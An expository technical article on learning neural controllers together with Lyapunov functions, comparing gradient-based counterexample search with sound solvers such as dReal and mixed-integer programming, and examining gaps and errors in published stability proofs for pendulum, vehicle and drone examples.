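# Training neural controllers with gradient-based counterexample search, and when the regions they learn can be trusted

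## Stability regions, counterexamples and proofs

A controller is a rule that takes the state of a machine, such as the angle and speed of a joint, and sets the force that the motors apply. In a neural controller, a neural network computes this force. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers inside it, until the controller behaves well on example states. Neural controllers perform well on many robotics tasks, but successful trials cover only the states tested. Control theorists want a proof that the machine settles at its target from every state in some region. The standard tool for such a proof is a function of the state that decreases along every motion of the machine, an idea that goes back to Aleksandr Lyapunov's work of 1892.

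No general recipe exists for finding such a function when the machine is nonlinear, so researchers increasingly train one, often as a second neural network, together with the controller. Training uses finitely many states, but the proof must cover infinitely many. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) points out that a network can satisfy the conditions at every sampled point and still break them elsewhere. Training therefore needs a way to find states where the conditions fail. An exact solver can do this slowly, while gradient ascent takes less computation but is not guaranteed to find all of them.

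### The pendulum and its region of attraction

The usual test case is the inverted pendulum, a pole with a mass at its upper end and a motor at the hinge below. Richards and colleagues (2018), in *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, write its motion as

mℓ²θ̈ = mgℓ sin θ − βθ̇ + u

where θ is the angle from upright, m the mass, ℓ the length of the pole, g the gravitational acceleration, β the friction and u the torque of the motor. Two numbers, the angle θ and the angular speed θ̇, make up the state, which the following pages write as x. The target is the upright pole at rest, x = 0. Gravity enters with a positive sign, so it pushes a tilted pole further over.

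*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) uses typical values, with a mass of 1 kg, a pole of 1 m and a torque of up to 15 newton metres. Gravity exerts a torque of at most mgℓ = 9.81 newton metres on this pole, so the motor can overpower it at any angle. A weaker motor makes the problem much harder. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) limited the torque to a third of mgℓ in one experiment. Such a motor can hold the pole still only where sin θ is at most 1/3, within about 19.5 degrees of upright. Further out, it has to use the pole's existing speed, or let the pole fall and swing it up again.

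A digital controller acts at short, fixed intervals, so we can describe the motion in steps. At each step, the controller computes a torque from the current state, and the state and torque together determine the next state. The system together with its controller is the *closed loop*, in which each state x has exactly one successor, written x⁺. The *region of attraction* is the set of starting states from which the closed loop converges to the target. For a nonlinear system, its exact shape is usually too hard to find, so the practical aim is to prove convergence from as large a subset of it as possible. The full region can be much larger than the proven subset. In *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021) simulated a pendulum from states outside the region they had verified, including some outside the box in which they had run their checks, and the trajectories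 still reached the target.

### Why decrease and containment imply convergence

A *Lyapunov function* V assigns each state a number that is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and falls as the closed-loop system moves. The energy of a swinging door with a damper behaves similarly. For the pendulum, V is like a bowl above the plane of angle and speed, lowest at the upright rest position. A *sublevel set* contains all states where V is below a threshold ρ, which correspond to the part of the bowl under a water line at height ρ. If V is quadratic, the outline of this set is an ellipse.

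Training and checking take place in a *region of interest* B, normally a box with an upper and a lower limit for each state variable. Following Yang and colleagues, let S be the part of the sublevel set that lies in the box, S = {x in B : V(x) < ρ}. Two conditions must hold for every x in S:

V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x)  and  x⁺ lies in B,

with κ a fixed number between 0 and 1. The first is the *decrease condition*. The second keeps the next state inside the box.

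The proof of convergence starts from any state x in S. The decrease condition gives V(x⁺) ≤ V(x) < ρ, and the second condition puts x⁺ in the box, so x⁺ is also in S. The same argument applies at every later step, so the trajectory never leaves S. The decrease condition therefore holds at each step, so after t steps V is at most (1 − κ)ᵗ times its starting value. With κ = 0.1, V falls below one per cent of its starting value within 44 steps.

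The last step is to show that when V is small, the state is near the target. For any ball around the target, however small, V is continuous and positive on the rest of the closed box, so it has a positive minimum there. Once V has dropped below that minimum, the state must be inside the ball. Since this holds for every ball, the state converges to the target.

The condition about the box is easy to overlook, but discrete-time systems need it because their state moves in jumps. A jump can carry the state out of both the sublevel set and the box, to a place where V is small again. Nobody has checked the decrease condition there, so the proof no longer holds. In continuous time, the state would have to cross the boundary of the sublevel set to escape, which it cannot do while V is decreasing. Chang, Roohi and Gao (2019), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, work in continuous time, where the decrease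 condition requires the time derivative of V along the motion to be negative. They can therefore accept any level set that lies entirely inside the checked domain.

The factor κ gives a rate of convergence but is not needed to prove convergence. In *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems*, Bof, Carli and Schenato (2018) prove convergence near the target from the weaker requirement that V(x⁺) < V(x) at every state except the target. Suppose, for contradiction, that V levelled off at some c > 0. The state would then stay in a closed ring around the target. The drop in V per step is continuous and positive on that ring, so it has a positive minimum γ. Once V came within γ of c, the next step would take it below c, which is a contradiction. If V only never rises, the state stays close to the target but need not approach it.

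A well-chosen form for V can remove part of the checking. Yang and colleagues define V as the absolute difference between a network's output at x and at the target, plus a term that is positive everywhere except at the target. This V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else whatever the weights are, so only the decrease condition and the condition about the box remain to be proved. Chang and colleagues train an ordinary network as V, so they also have to check its sign.

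### Training as a min-max problem

Call the quantity

F(x) = V(x⁺) − (1 − κ)V(x)

the *violation* at x. Where it is positive, the decrease condition fails. Training then amounts to choosing the weights w of the controller and of V so as to make the worst violation in the box as small as possible:

minimise over w the maximum over x in B of F(x).

A *counterexample* is a state at which the condition fails. If the designer requires a decrease only inside S, states with V(x) ≥ ρ are not counterexamples, but a successor outside the box also counts as a violation.

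An error in the inner maximisation can leave a false claim standing, whereas a poor outer minimisation only wastes time, because any weights that meet the conditions will do, however they were found. Chang and colleagues use an objective of the same form, with further penalties for the sign of V. They conclude that sampling is inadequate for the inner maximisation, which needs a global search with a complete guarantee, so they use a logic solver for it.

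Most systems in this field attack the problem with a loop that goes by the name of *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis*, or CEGIS. *Learning Control Lyapunov Functions from Counterexamples and Demonstrations* (2018) traces it to Solar-Lezama and colleagues, who worked on the verification of computer programs. For a neural controller it runs as follows:

1. Draw some states from the box and train the controller and V until the violation at these states is gone.
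2. Freeze the weights and look for counterexamples in the box.
3. If there are any, add them to the training states, resume training, and go back to step 2.
4. If there are none, stop.

Abate, Ahmed and colleagues (2020) describe a short run in *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks*. After the first round of training, a logic solver found a state that violated the conditions. The learner retrained with this state included, and the new V satisfied the conditions at all the samples and at the added state, but the solver found a different counterexample. After the third round, the solver proved that no counterexample existed, and the loop ended. Some runs take longer, and adding one state at a time can lead the network to correct V at that state but not around it. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) therefore describes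 adding several points near each counterexample.

The loop can use different search methods in step 2. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) offers three, alone or in combination: gradient ascent, a generative network that produces suspicious states, and a swarm of trial points that move through the box. The meaning of step 4 depends on this choice. In *PolarNet*'s (2026) summary of the common scheme, the controller is "considered stable" once no counterexample can be found. This is justified in the run that Abate and colleagues describe, because the solver's failure to find a counterexample proves that none exists. Gradient ascent can miss counterexamples, so its failure to find one doesn't prove that the controller is stable.

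### Searching with gradients

*Projected gradient descent*, or PGD, came to this field from research on image classifiers. Despite the name, the version used here goes uphill. It starts from many random states in the box and repeats, for each of them,

x ← Π_B( x + α∇F(x) )

with the weights held fixed. The gradient ∇F(x) points in the direction in which the violation grows fastest. For the pendulum it has two components, one for the angle and one for the speed. The number α is the step size, and Π_B projects the result back onto the box, i.e. it resets any coordinate that has overshot a limit to that limit. A graphics processor can move thousands of states in this way at once, and each step needs little more than one evaluation of the networks and one of their gradient.

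In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used a variant of the update that keeps only the signs of the gradient. They also had a min-max problem, which was to train a classifier so that the worst small change to an image does the least harm. To test the inner search, they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different local maxima, but the losses there were all similar, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based methods would do no better.

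That is reassuring for image classifiers, and it explains much of the method's popularity. But Mądry and colleagues also note that their experiments do not rule out isolated maxima with much larger values. The chance that a random restart finds a maximum is proportional to the volume of starting points from which gradient ascent reaches it, so a high maximum that few starting points lead to is unlikely to appear in such a histogram. This may be tolerable for a classifier that fails on a few odd images in a million, but a stability proof must hold for every state in the region it covers.

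### What a hit, a miss and a proof establish

Let M be the worst violation over the box. The search returns a state and its violation, which is a lower bound on M because M is the maximum. A *verifier*, a program meant to prove that a condition holds at every state of a set, instead computes an upper bound U on M.

If the search returns a positive violation, M is positive and the region, with this V, is refuted, which anyone can check by inserting the state into the formula. If it returns zero or less, M may still equal that value or anything higher. U ≤ 0 proves the region, but U > 0 alone doesn't settle the question, because M may be far below U. If the search finds no positive violation and U > 0, the question remains open. More search could then refute the region but not prove it, which would require tighter bounds.

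Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, use the two limits together. Their verifier runs PGD first, because finding a counterexample settles the question immediately. If PGD finds none, the verifier computes the bounds, which take more computation. If it runs out of time before finding a counterexample or a proof, the result is "inconclusive".

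*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Arnon and colleagues, 2019) defines a verifier as *sound* if the property holds whenever the verifier returns "holds". A verifier is *complete* if it never returns "unknown" and the property fails whenever it returns "violated". Many fast verifiers are sound but incomplete because they replace the exact range of a network's outputs with a larger set that is easier to compute. That set can include outputs that violate the property even though the network never produces them. Gradient search would be unsound if failing to find a counterexample counted as "holds". A region that has only passed such a search is a *candidate region*, and it becomes a *certified region* when a verifier completes the proof.

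Yarbrough and colleagues prove that checking a Lyapunov function built from a network of piecewise linear units is co-NP-complete. A single failing state is short evidence that a candidate function is invalid, but nobody knows of comparably short evidence for every valid candidate. Unless P equals NP, no algorithm can settle all cases in polynomial time. This imbalance between refuting and proving is part of the problem itself, so a better program would not remove it.

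A counterexample refutes only the claim that a particular V decreases throughout a particular region, so the closed loop may still be stable. Yarbrough and colleagues give the example of a two-variable system in which every trajectory converges to the origin. An early candidate V with eight neurons divided the box into 16 pieces and violated the conditions in ten of them. The remedy there is a better V. In other cases it is a lower threshold ρ or a different controller, and the counterexample alone is not enough to determine which.

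### A violation that gradient ascent misses

A one-dimensional example makes these statements concrete. Let the state be a number in [−1, 1], let the next state be 0.5x, and take V = x² and κ = 0.1. The violation is

F(x) = 0.25x² − 0.9x² = −0.65x²,

which is never positive. The decrease condition holds everywhere, and M is 0, reached at the target.

Even in this example, a crude verifier fails at first. Suppose it bounds the two terms separately over the whole interval. The term 0.25x² is at most 0.25 and the term 0.9x² is at least 0, so U = 0.25 and the verifier cannot prove the condition, although it is true. On the smaller interval from 0.5 to 1, the same calculation gives U = 0.25 − 0.225 = 0.025, which is still positive. Splitting this interval at 0.75 proves the condition there, because U is about −0.08 from 0.5 to 0.75 and about −0.26 from 0.75 to 1. Practical verifiers also combine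 guaranteed bounds with repeated splitting, but their bounds are much better. Splitting does not help the crude method next to the target, because an interval from 0 to b gives U = 0.25b², which is positive for every b > 0. Real verifiers have a related difficulty close to the target, where the violation approaches zero. Chang and colleagues exclude a tiny ball around the target from the check, and Li and colleagues allow a small tolerance.

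Now suppose a defect makes the next state 1.0 instead of about 0.4 in a narrow band of width 0.002 around x = 0.8. The defect could be a flat-topped bump with very steep sides, which a neural network can easily represent. At x = 0.8 the violation is 1 − 0.9 × 0.64 = 0.424, so the condition clearly fails.

Gradient ascent has nothing to guide it there. Outside the bump the gradient is −1.3x, which points towards 0 from both sides. With a step size of 0.5 each step multiplies the state by 0.35, so even a trial state that starts at 1 lands at 0.35 and passes over the bump. All such runs end near the target and return a violation just below zero. Only a start inside the bump finds the counterexample. The same is true, for any step size, if the search maximises a violation clipped at zero, as in the training loss of Yang and colleagues: wherever the condition holds, the clipped function is flat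 and the trial states do not move at all. (With the unclipped violation and very small steps, starts between the bump and 1 would walk into it on their way to 0. That is a peculiarity of the line, where there is no way around.)

The bump covers a length of 0.002 in an interval of length 2, or one part in a thousand. The probability that 1,000 independent random starts all miss it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, about 0.37. Reducing this to below one per cent takes about 4,600 starts, which is very little computation for a modern processor, so brute force is workable in one dimension.

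A search that finds no violation becomes weaker evidence that none exists as the number of state variables grows. A drone that moves in a vertical plane has six: two positions, a tilt and their three speeds. Suppose the *basin* of a violation, meaning all the starts from which the ascent reaches it, extends over a tenth of each side of the box. On a line, 100 random starts would almost never miss a basin this wide. In six dimensions, the basin occupies 0.1⁶, or one millionth, of the volume. A search with 100,000 starts misses it with probability 0.999999¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰, about 0.90, and bringing this below one per cent takes about 4.6 million starts. In practice the size of the basin is unknown, so one cannot calculate the probability that a search has missed a violation.

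A violation's size and the odds of missing it don't determine how much harm it does. In the example, the state goes from 0.8 to 1.0, then to 0.5, and still converges, so the violation only invalidates the proof. If the bump instead sent the state to 0.8, every state in the band would end up at 0.8 and stay there. That violation would be smaller, about 0.064, and just as likely to be missed.

Researchers have deliberately hidden violations of this kind in real networks. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 classifiers with a two-part loss. One part forced a wrong answer at chosen inputs, but only by a small margin, because a large margin made these inputs easier for attacks to find. The other part penalised any counterexamples found by repeatedly running an adversarial attack such as PGD. After the researchers discarded every planted input that a stronger attack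 could still find, 206 counterexamples remained. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) reports that the competition included a related set of problems, also with counterexamples designed to be hard for PGD to find.

Zhou and colleagues planted their counterexamples deliberately, and in classifiers, so the number doesn't measure how often neural controllers have such defects by accident. But the second part of their loss works much like a counterexample-guided loop that searches only with PGD. Each round of that loop removes violations that PGD can find and doesn't penalize the others. If PGD finds no violations after training, that is therefore weaker evidence that none exist than it would be for a network that had never been trained against PGD.

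## Neural Lyapunov Control (2019): a logic solver inside the training loop

Chang and colleagues run the counterexample-guided loop with a search that cannot miss a violation. A *learner* adjusts the controller and V by gradient descent on sampled states, and a *falsifier*, the logic solver dReal, searches for counterexamples. Training ends only when dReal proves that none exist, so the learned function needs no separate verification.

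In continuous time, the rate of change of V along the motion, written V̇, has to be negative. If the state moves with velocity f(x) under the current controller, this rate is

V̇(x) = ∂V/∂x₁ · f₁(x) + … + ∂V/∂xₙ · fₙ(x).

### The learner

For N sampled states, the learner minimises

L = (1/N) Σ [ max(0, −V(xᵢ)) + max(0, V̇(xᵢ)) ] + V(0)².

The first term penalises states where V is negative, the second penalises states where V grows, and the last pulls V towards zero at the target. Every true Lyapunov function brings this loss to zero, but so does the function that is zero everywhere. The falsifier rules that function out because it treats V(x) = 0 away from the target as a violation. Chang and colleagues can also add a term that rewards large V at the sampled states, which they use to enlarge the region of attraction.

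V is a small network with tanh activations. The popular ReLU units would not do, because they have kinks and the method needs the derivatives of V at every state. For the pendulum, V has six hidden units and 25 adjustable numbers in all, as listed in *Neural Lyapunov Control Appendix*. The controller is simpler still. In nearly all cases it is a linear function of the state, and for the pendulum it is

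u = −23.17θ − 6.80θ̇.

Gradient descent rarely finds a good controller from random starting values. Chang and colleagues therefore begin with the *linear-quadratic regulator* (LQR), a standard linear controller computed from a linear approximation of the system near the target. However, V can start from random weights. *Augmented Neural Lyapunov Control*, a later extension, does not need a precomputed controller and also improves how counterexamples are generated.

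### What dReal has to decide

The falsifier receives the negation of what the designer wants to prove:

‖x‖² ≥ ε  and  ( V(x) ≤ 0  or  V̇(x) ≥ 0 ).

Any state that satisfies this formula is a counterexample. If no state in the domain satisfies it, the conditions hold everywhere in the domain outside a small ball of radius √ε around the target.

dReal belongs to the family of *SMT solvers* (for "satisfiability modulo theories"), programs that decide whether any values of the variables make a logical formula true. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* describes its procedure. Like the crude verifier in the one-dimensional example, the solver bounds V and V̇ over a box of states, here with interval arithmetic, and splits the box if the bounds do not settle the question. It stops when it has proved the conditions in every box or when an undecided box has become narrower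 than a set precision δ.

If dReal returns "unsatisfiable", it has proved that no state satisfies the formula. If it returns "δ-satisfiable", some state satisfies a slightly loosened version of the formula, for instance with V̇(x) ≥ −δ in place of V̇(x) ≥ 0. Chang and colleagues use δ = 0.01, so dReal can return a state where V̇ = −0.005 as a counterexample even though that state meets the decrease condition. An algorithm that always gives one of these two answers correctly is *δ-complete*. In the terms used for verifiers, dReal is sound but not complete, because it can report violations that do not exist.

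The returned states join the training set without labels, because the loss computes how badly each one violates the conditions. A false alarm therefore cannot corrupt the final proof, but it can waste a round. If V is positive and V̇ = −0.005 at a returned state, the loss above is zero there, so training on that state does not change V. A safety margin in the loss avoids this. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* trains V̇ to stay below −0.01‖x‖² (in rescaled coordinates) and warns that too small a margin can slow the solver badly.

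Abate and colleagues' 2020 method divides the work between learner and solver in the same way, but it learns V for systems that have no controller to train. Their group later released the approach as a software tool called Fossil.

### The ball around the target

The formula excludes a ball around the target because dReal could otherwise never finish. V̇ is zero at the target and tiny close to it, so all nearby states fall in the range where false alarms occur. For example, if V̇ = −2x² and δ = 0.01, this range extends about 0.07 on either side of the target. Chang and colleagues justify the exclusion by citing numerical problems such as underflow, and add that disturbances this small are physically insignificant.

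An ordinary network also has genuine violations near the target. With the printed weights, the pendulum's V is about 0.21 at the target instead of 0. This is harmless by itself, because subtracting a constant from V leaves V̇ unchanged. But V also slopes at the target, by about 0.007 per radian in the direction of the angle, so its lowest point lies slightly off the target. Very close to the target, V̇ is then approximately linear in the state, negative on one side and positive on the other. The decrease condition therefore fails at some states arbitrarily close to the target, and the formula omits them only because they lie in the excluded ball.

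With the ball excluded, the proof shows that every trajectory from a level set inside the domain reaches the ball, but not that it then converges to the target. Chang and colleagues trained with ε = 0.25, which excludes a ball of radius 0.5, and checked the finished functions again with smaller values. The second check matters most for the two-link robot because its whole domain has a radius of 0.5, so the training value leaves only the outermost shell to check.

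### Systems, regions and running times

The table gives the results for four systems. Path following means steering a wheeled vehicle along a circle. The ducted fan is a small aircraft that hovers on the thrust of a propeller, and the two-link robot is a double pendulum with a motor at each joint. Chang and colleagues don't give a unit for the times, which are presumably in seconds.

| System | State variables | Radius of the checked domain | Radius of the excluded ball | Learning time | Solver time |
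|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 6 | 0.2 | 25.5 | 0.6 |
| Path following | 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 36.3 | 0.2 |
| Ducted fan | 6 | not given | 0.1 | 1,455 | 51 |
| Two-link robot | 4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 6,000 | 458 |

The appendix adds a three-link robot with six state variables, again with a domain of radius 0.5, but no running time.

Chang and colleagues report regions of attraction 300 to 600 per cent larger than those of LQR. For the pendulum, they also compare the disc of radius 6, where their V meets the conditions, with an ellipse with diameters of 1.75 and 1.2 from a *sum-of-squares* method, which searches for V among polynomials. The two are not the same kind of set, because the region proven by their own method is the largest level set of V that fits inside the disc, not the disc itself.

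The account of the sum-of-squares result also appears inconsistent. Chang and colleagues write that this polynomial V passed the solver's complete check, but that many simulated trajectories escaped from its region. No trajectory can leave a level set on which V has been proved to decrease, so the region they drew must differ from the one the solver checked.

The pendulum was an easy case in one respect, because the published controller has no torque limit. Gravity exerts at most about 0.74 newton metres on the pendulum, which weighs 0.15 kg and is half a metre long. At a tilt of one radian, the controller applies 23 newton metres, about 31 times as much.

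For the ducted fan and the linked robots, Chang and colleagues "numerically relaxed the conditions slightly" once learning had converged, so that dReal would not run into numerical problems. The paper does not give the amount and refers readers to the project website for details, but the page has none. If the relaxed condition lets V rise slightly at some states, proving that condition does not establish that V decreases there. That leaves two unqualified results, both for systems with two state variables, and one of these has a separate problem.

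### Why the solver limits the size of the problem

In these experiments the solver took less time than the learner, but solver time grew faster. From the pendulum to the two-link robot, learning time rose by a factor of about 235 and solver time by a factor of about 760.

Part of the reason is the number of boxes. Dividing each side of the domain into 100 pieces gives 10,000 boxes for two state variables and a trillion for six. dReal avoids much of this work by splitting boxes only where necessary, but it has to split more often when its bounds are loose. Interval arithmetic bounds each term separately, without accounting for the same state entering every neuron, so adding neurons tends to loosen the bounds. Complicated equations of motion tend to loosen them too. The two-link robot's accelerations come from inverting a matrix whose entries depend on the angles, which may be why it took nine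 times as much solver time as the ducted fan despite having fewer state variables.

Yang and colleagues similarly argue that general-purpose solvers do not exploit the layered structure of a network and reach their limits when the controller, the dynamics and V are nested inside one another. In their view, this is why work based on SMT solvers produced only simple controllers. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out practical drawbacks in *Lyapunov Stability Learning with Nonlinear Control via Inductive Biases*. The user has to extract the trained weights and write out the network, its derivative and the dynamics in basic arithmetic operations, and the solver usually runs only on the CPU.

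In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025), Li, Zhong and colleagues ran dReal on their own learned functions. It returned no answer for a pole balanced on a cart, a system with four state variables.

### A target that is not an equilibrium

Yang and colleagues write that the 2019 method "suffered beyond 2 dimensions" and mention, without describing them, errors and reproducibility problems that others have reported. Li and colleagues (2025) describe one error, which someone had also reported in an issue on the project's code repository. The issue was still open when they wrote.

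The error is in the controller's output at the target. A system can rest at its target only if the controller supplies the input that holds it there, the *equilibrium input*. The published code uses a controller without a constant term, so its output at the target is always zero. This is correct for the pendulum, because an upright pole needs no torque, but a vehicle on a circular path needs a nonzero input to keep its wheels turned.

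The printed equations show the consequence. Let d be the vehicle's distance from the path and φ its heading error, both zero at the target. There, the heading error changes at the rate

φ̇ = (v/ℓ) tan u − vκ,

where v is the speed, ℓ the length of the vehicle, u the steering angle and κ the curvature of the path. The learned controller is u = −0.8471d − 1.6414φ, which is zero at the target, so φ̇ = −vκ. The wheels point straight ahead while the path bends away, and the vehicle leaves the target at once.

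Lyapunov's theorem assumes that the target is an equilibrium. The formula given to dReal doesn't contain this assumption, so the solver can prove its formula correctly although the system never settles at the target. A one-dimensional example shows how. A steady push moves the state x to the right, so that ẋ = 0.05 + u, and holding it at 0 takes u = −0.05. Suppose that the controller is u = −x, without a constant term, and that V = x². Then

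ẋ = 0.05 − x  and  V̇ = 2x(0.05 − x).

On the domain from −1 to 1, excluding the ball |x| < 0.1, V is positive. V̇ is −0.01 at x = 0.1 and −0.03 at x = −0.1, and it becomes more negative further out. No state satisfies the formula, so dReal correctly returns "unsatisfiable". Yet every trajectory converges to 0.05, and a state that starts at the target drifts away from it. The violations are all inside the excluded ball. For example, V̇ is +0.0012 at x = 0.02.

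The proof is still useful because it shows that every trajectory comes within 0.1 of the target. A smaller ball would also have exposed the error. With a radius of 0.04, the checked domain includes the point 0.05. The state does not move there, so V̇ is zero and the formula has a solution.

The same reasoning raises a doubt about the path-following result. The vehicle can keep a constant distance from the circle only if its heading error is zero, so its steering angle comes entirely from the term −0.8471d. Inside the excluded ball, d is at most 0.1 and the steering angle at most 0.085 radians. With the printed equations, this is enough to follow a circle of radius 1 only if the vehicle is shorter than about a tenth of that radius. For a longer vehicle, the resting point lies outside the ball, and if it lies within the domain, dReal should have returned it as a counterexample. The appendix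 does not give the vehicle's length, so it is unclear whether the formula that passed the check described this vehicle.

The ducted fan may have the same defect, although Li and colleagues do not mention it. Hovering takes a steady upward force equal to the weight, but the printed controllers for the fan also have no constant terms to supply it. Unless the printed thrust means the deviation from that force, the target is not an equilibrium.

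The mistake also occurs in later work. Li and colleagues tested the controllers that Wang and Fazlyab released alongside a method published in 2024, and none gave the right input at the target. Even for a system as simple as a mass pushed along a line, the controller's output at rest was 0.3733 instead of 0.

A simple fix, which doesn't require a solver, is to subtract the network's output at the target from its output at every state, then add the equilibrium input. The controller then gives the equilibrium input at the target whatever the weights are. Both Yang et al. and Li et al. build their controllers this way. As of March 2026, Chang et al.'s project page had neither a correction nor a reply.

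### Proving the decrease near the target

The remedy makes the target an equilibrium but leaves the conditions unproven inside the excluded ball. Lu and colleagues object to the ball itself, since it can lead to "fake results deceiving the verifier" and to controllers that do not stabilise the system. They drop both the ball and the external solver, and choose forms for V and the controller that are meant to satisfy most of the conditions before training starts. As printed, their construction does not guarantee that V is positive away from the target. The term meant to ensure this depends only on the sum of the deviations from the target, so it is zero at a state such as (0.3, −0.3), and the sign of V there again depends on what the network has learned.

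Other researchers keep dReal for most of the domain and use a separate proof for the ball around the equilibrium. Near an equilibrium, a smooth system behaves almost like a linear one, ẋ = Ax, and if that linear system is stable, a quadratic Lyapunov function for it can be calculated exactly. The proof then has to show that, within a certain distance of the equilibrium, the nonlinear part is too small to stop this function from decreasing.

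Bechihi and Kapnopoulos (2025), in *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems*, build this calculation into V. Their function is the square of a network's output, measured relative to its output at the target, plus a quadratic term xᵀPx. After choosing the network's weights, they set P so that the quadratic parts of the two terms add up to the exact Lyapunov function of the linear system. This gives

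V̇(x) = −α‖x‖² + ρ(x),

where α is a positive number and the remainder ρ shrinks faster than ‖x‖² near the target. Bounds on the weights and on the derivatives of the dynamics then yield a radius within which ρ cannot outweigh the first term. V is certain to decrease in this ball, and dReal has to check only the states outside it.

For that check, they divide the learned region into small squares, one around each point of a 50 × 50 grid, and run dReal on the squares in parallel. If dReal finds a counterexample in a square, they remove that square's grid point and all the points where V is higher. The method verified networks with 512 hidden neurons, while the 2019 pendulum network had six. But both test systems have only two state variables, and Bechihi and Kapnopoulos assume that the target is already stable and don't train a controller.

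*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data*, from August 2026, applies the same division to learned controllers. It uses gradient search for most of the training and calls dReal only when that search finds no more violations. If dReal finds one, training continues with states sampled around it added to the data. The controller and V each have 80 hidden neurons, and both are zero at the target by construction. In one of the two examples, an electromagnet needs a constant voltage to hold an iron ball in the air. The controller adds its output to this voltage, which avoids the error in the 2019 paper.

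Both examples have three state variables, and dReal proved the conditions outside the ball in each. The paper also calculates the largest ball radius that the local argument covers. In rescaled coordinates, the first example, the chaotic Lorenz system, has a ball of radius 0.1 and a limit of 0.83. The magnet has a ball of radius 0.04 and a limit of 0.062.

These limits are not fully proven because they depend on the curvature of the closed-loop dynamics near the target, which the paper estimates by taking the largest value at densely sampled states. The true maximum may be higher. Because the limit is inversely proportional to the curvature, the Lorenz result would still hold if the true maximum were eight times the sampled one, but the magnet result would fail at about 1.6 times. The local argument also uses the estimate outside the ball where the samples were taken. A guaranteed bound on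 the curvature over the whole of the larger ball would fix both problems. The proof outside the ball is already rigorous, but without such a bound, the argument for convergence to the target itself relies on sampling.

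## Discrete-time control (2023): gradient search backed by a mixed-integer solver

The discrete-time decrease condition contains no derivative of V, unlike the condition that Chang and colleagues gave to dReal. V and the controller can therefore use *ReLU* units, which leave positive inputs unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. A ReLU network is linear on each of many pieces of the state space, so *mixed-integer linear programming* solvers can find its exact maximum over a box.

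*Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (Dai et al., 2021) built a counterexample-guided loop around a mixed-integer solver. The loop was slow and required the dynamics to be a neural network too. *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (Wu et al., 2023) removed that requirement and used gradient ascent for most of the counterexample search.

### Writing a network as linear constraints

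A mixed-integer linear program maximises a linear expression under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to 0 or 1. To put a ReLU into this form, let y be its input and w its output, and suppose that y always lies between l < 0 and u > 0. Add a binary variable a and require

w ≥ 0,  w ≥ y,  w ≤ ua,  w ≤ y − l(1 − a).

If a = 1, the second and fourth constraints force w = y, and the first then requires y ≥ 0. If a = 0, the first and third force w = 0, and the second requires y ≤ 0. The constraints therefore reproduce the ReLU exactly. (The 2023 paper prints the last one without the term y, which would make every output zero. This is presumably a misprint.)

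The limits l and u must hold for every state in the box. If y can reach 5 but u is 3, the constraints exclude all states with y above 3, and if the only counterexamples are among them, the solver wrongly reports that there are none. Limits that are too wide avoid this error but slow the solver down. Wu and colleagues calculate the limits by *interval bound propagation*, which bounds the value of each neuron, layer by layer, over the whole box of inputs.

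The program for the decrease condition contains the controller once and V twice, at x and at x⁺. Every neuron that can switch between its two pieces adds a binary variable. The solver fixes some of these variables, lets the others take fractional values and solves the resulting linear program, which gives an upper bound on the violation for every combination of the unfixed variables. If the bound is no higher than the largest violation found so far, the solver discards all these combinations. Otherwise it fixes another variable. In the worst case, the running time grows exponentially with the number of binary variables.

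### The 2021 method and its model of the dynamics

Dai and colleagues simulated many pairs of states and torques for the pendulum and trained a small network to predict the next state. This network has 10 hidden neurons, the controller has 4, and V has 16, which count twice. That makes 46 neurons that can switch, with up to 2⁴⁶ (about 70 trillion) combinations, although the solver normally examines only a small fraction of them. For a drone in three dimensions, with 12 state variables, the number of neurons rises to 116.

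The solver returns the state with the largest violation, along with other counterexamples found during the search. Dai and colleagues compared adding these states to the training set with lowering the largest violation directly by gradient descent on the weights. On small boxes, the pendulum took 8 seconds with the growing training set and 224 seconds with the direct method. For a planar drone, both methods took about 1,000 seconds. For a drone in three dimensions, the training-set method had not finished after five days, while the direct method took 66 hours. Dai and colleagues suspect that a limited set of counterexamples leads to overfitting when there are many state variables, but they ran the three-dimensional comparison only three times.

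The resulting proof applies to the network model of the dynamics, and the real machine may behave differently. The model's mean squared error was around 10⁻⁶ for the pendulum and the planar drone, but around 10⁻⁴ for the drone in three dimensions, because a more accurate network would have been too large for the solver. When Dai and colleagues simulated the three-dimensional drone with the original equations, it always reached its target, but V sometimes rose on the way, so the decrease condition is false for those equations. A smaller model error makes such violations less likely but cannot rule them out, since the proof includes no bound on the difference between the model and the machine.

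The controllers still performed well in simulations with the original equations. The planar drone reached its target from 9,996 of 10,000 random starting states, compared with 8,078 for LQR. The solver's numerical tolerance leaves a further small gap in the proof, because training stopped once the largest violation was on the order of 10⁻⁶ rather than exactly zero.

### Enclosing the original equations

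Wu and colleagues keep the original equations, in time steps of 0.05 seconds, and enclose them between linear bounds. They divide the region of interest into smaller boxes and, for each box, calculate one linear function that is never above the next state x⁺ and another that is never below it. In the mixed-integer program, x⁺ can take any value between the two. These values always include the true next state, so if none of them produces a violation, the true dynamics don't either.

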